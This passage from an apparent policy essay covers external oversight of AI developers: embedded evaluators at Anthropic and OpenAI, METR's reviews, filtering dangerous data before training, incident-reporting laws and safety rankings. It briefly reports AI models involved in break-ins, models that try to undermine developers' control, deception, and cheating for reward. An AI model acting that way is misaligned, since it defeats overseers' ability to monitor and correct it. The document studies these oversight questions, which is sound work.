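Outsiders could hold a company to its promises if they could see what it was doing. Until recently, most outside testers received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing that late could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures rather than on the model.

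In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

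That resembles the reasoning behind HECA. A site where nobody has yet lifted anything heavy may have a perfect injury record and no barricades. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise with each new model unless the safeguards improve too.

The private version also contained examples, missing from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

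Anthropic had by then agreed to go further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication but can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

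METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

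METR has shown some independence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor who depends on a company for access has a reason to be gentle, as England's hospital investigators sometimes were. But METR had wider access by October, so its criticism in May does not seem to have harmed it yet.

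Outside review has also led Anthropic to an incident it had overlooked. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's first search for break-ins missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, and that the company came across them only while preparing files for METR. The incident would probably have stayed hidden for longer if nobody had asked for the files. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

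OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and cheating for reward. This may be the most useful of the pilots for addressing drift, because it checks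 whether a metric deserves the attention it gets.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee level" access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

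A company that only wanted to look open could limit what assessors see, or delay anything risky until a six-week visit ended. Longer appointments would help, as would letting assessors choose what to inspect. Assessors could also publish figures that outsiders can't currently work out, such as how many promised corrective actions are complete and how a company divides its safety budget. Neither figure should reveal much to a competitor.

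### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous by using software to find and remove certain material, such as instructions for attacking computer networks, from the data before training. If this worked completely, it would be close to elimination, the top of the hierarchy of controls. Filtering is especially attractive to a company that publishes its models' weights, because the company cannot monitor or block what people do with a model on their own computers.

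The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it has since made public. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the new model's gain. The same drop doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that will barely hinder an attacker who can try several targets.

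Removal has worked better for biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer noticeably. They could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

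The difference is probably because a biological weapon depends on specialised facts, while hacking depends largely on skill at programming and reasoning. A model that can reason about how a program manages memory can work out how to exploit it without being trained on descriptions of attacks. Removing that ability would ruin the model for ordinary programming and for finding flaws before attackers do. But this explanation is uncertain, because the two cases also differ in model size and how the researchers tested them.

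A developer could exaggerate its success by removing mainly the material that helps with one well-known test. Moonshot's result is more believable because it is modest. With public weights, anyone can also try a different test or attempt to retrain the missing skill, which is a stronger check than most AI safety claims receive.

### What laws and rankings reward

Companies will put more into structural work if the people who judge them ask about it. Current AI laws focus mostly on how quickly companies report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories two days to report a serious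 disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Quick reports are useful when other companies can still protect themselves. But a developer could meet every reporting deadline without removing the cause of a single incident. SB 53 requires a short description of the incident but not a remedy. It also covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the 2026 break-ins may not have been reportable on that ground. The European code is better because it also calls for a root cause analysis and an account of the company's response, though not an assessment of how strong that response was.

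Legislators could add a second deadline, perhaps six months after the first, for the company to list the corrective actions it has completed and what each one makes impossible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes some way toward this. Under its principles for legislation, assessors with access similar to an employee's would check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described, a requirement that a company could not meet by sending a form on time.

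Public rankings have a different bias, toward what companies publish. For the July 2026 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Their evidence covered 37 indicators and came from a survey of the companies and public material, such as research papers and test results. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, helped by its relatively strong transparency. The evidence ended on 3 June, so it did not cover the unsealed test environments that Anthropic discovered in July. A later cut-off would have included them only if the company had chosen to disclose them.

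The Index also tells each company how to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Its first suggestion for four of the nine companies is to publish a full safety framework. A framework contains commitments that others can quote back to the company, but writing one doesn't necessarily make any model safer. The Index found that existing frameworks have "weak teeth", and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

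However, the experts looked beyond paperwork, and no company scored above C− for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. Reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention", and the Index advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Because each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence, a company cannot calculate exactly which document would raise its grade. This makes the experts' judgements harder to game than a fixed formula, but their quality depends on the evidence the experts receive. Reports from embedded assessors could improve that evidence next time.

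### When the new measures become targets

The main objection to these proposals is that a measure of structural work will become a target like any other. Companies would learn to produce actions that look strong and short lists of hazards, just as ambulance services learned to "correct" their recorded response times. Economists would expect this, and HECA expects it too.

But measures differ in how much a company gains by cheating. England's four-hour target worked well partly because it was hard to meet without faster care, and because death records provided an outside check. A count of safeguards can have both advantages if outsiders list the hazards and test a random sample of the safeguards. Suppose a developer reports that all its test environments are sealed, but one in ten is open. An assessor who tests 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one open environment (1 − 0.9^30).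 This makes a tested count the most resistant to cheating of the measures here, but it still leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of.

Checking that dangerous data has been removed is fairly easy when the model's weights are public, and much harder when they are not. The rule about strong actions depends on who grades them, although a replay leaves less room for argument. Inside access produces no score for a company to manipulate. The company could still manipulate the terms of access, but assessors can report that. A promised share of computing power is the easiest commitment to manipulate, because it measures spending rather than safety, outsiders cannot see it, and the company decides what counts.

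Some gaming of structural measures would also be fairly harmless. A developer that seals its test environments only to improve its score has still sealed them, whereas closing alerts for the same reason may achieve nothing. The more serious danger is that companies will favour whichever structural work is easiest to count. Isolation is easier to verify than a better way to train honest models, so a score made up of direct controls could draw researchers away from making models honest, which isolation cannot do. In the multitask model, this is the original problem again, except that effort shifts toward easily measured structural work instead of measurable response.

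For that reason, it seems wise not to tie bonuses or league tables to the count, as Oguz Erkal and Hallowell advise. A board could use the list of uncontrolled hazards to decide what to fund next, and assessors could publish the list instead of a single percentage. The board would also have to remove some other work, as Anthropic did when it stopped changing its training tasks. If staff already have a full schedule, they will probably keep the count up to date without adding safeguards.
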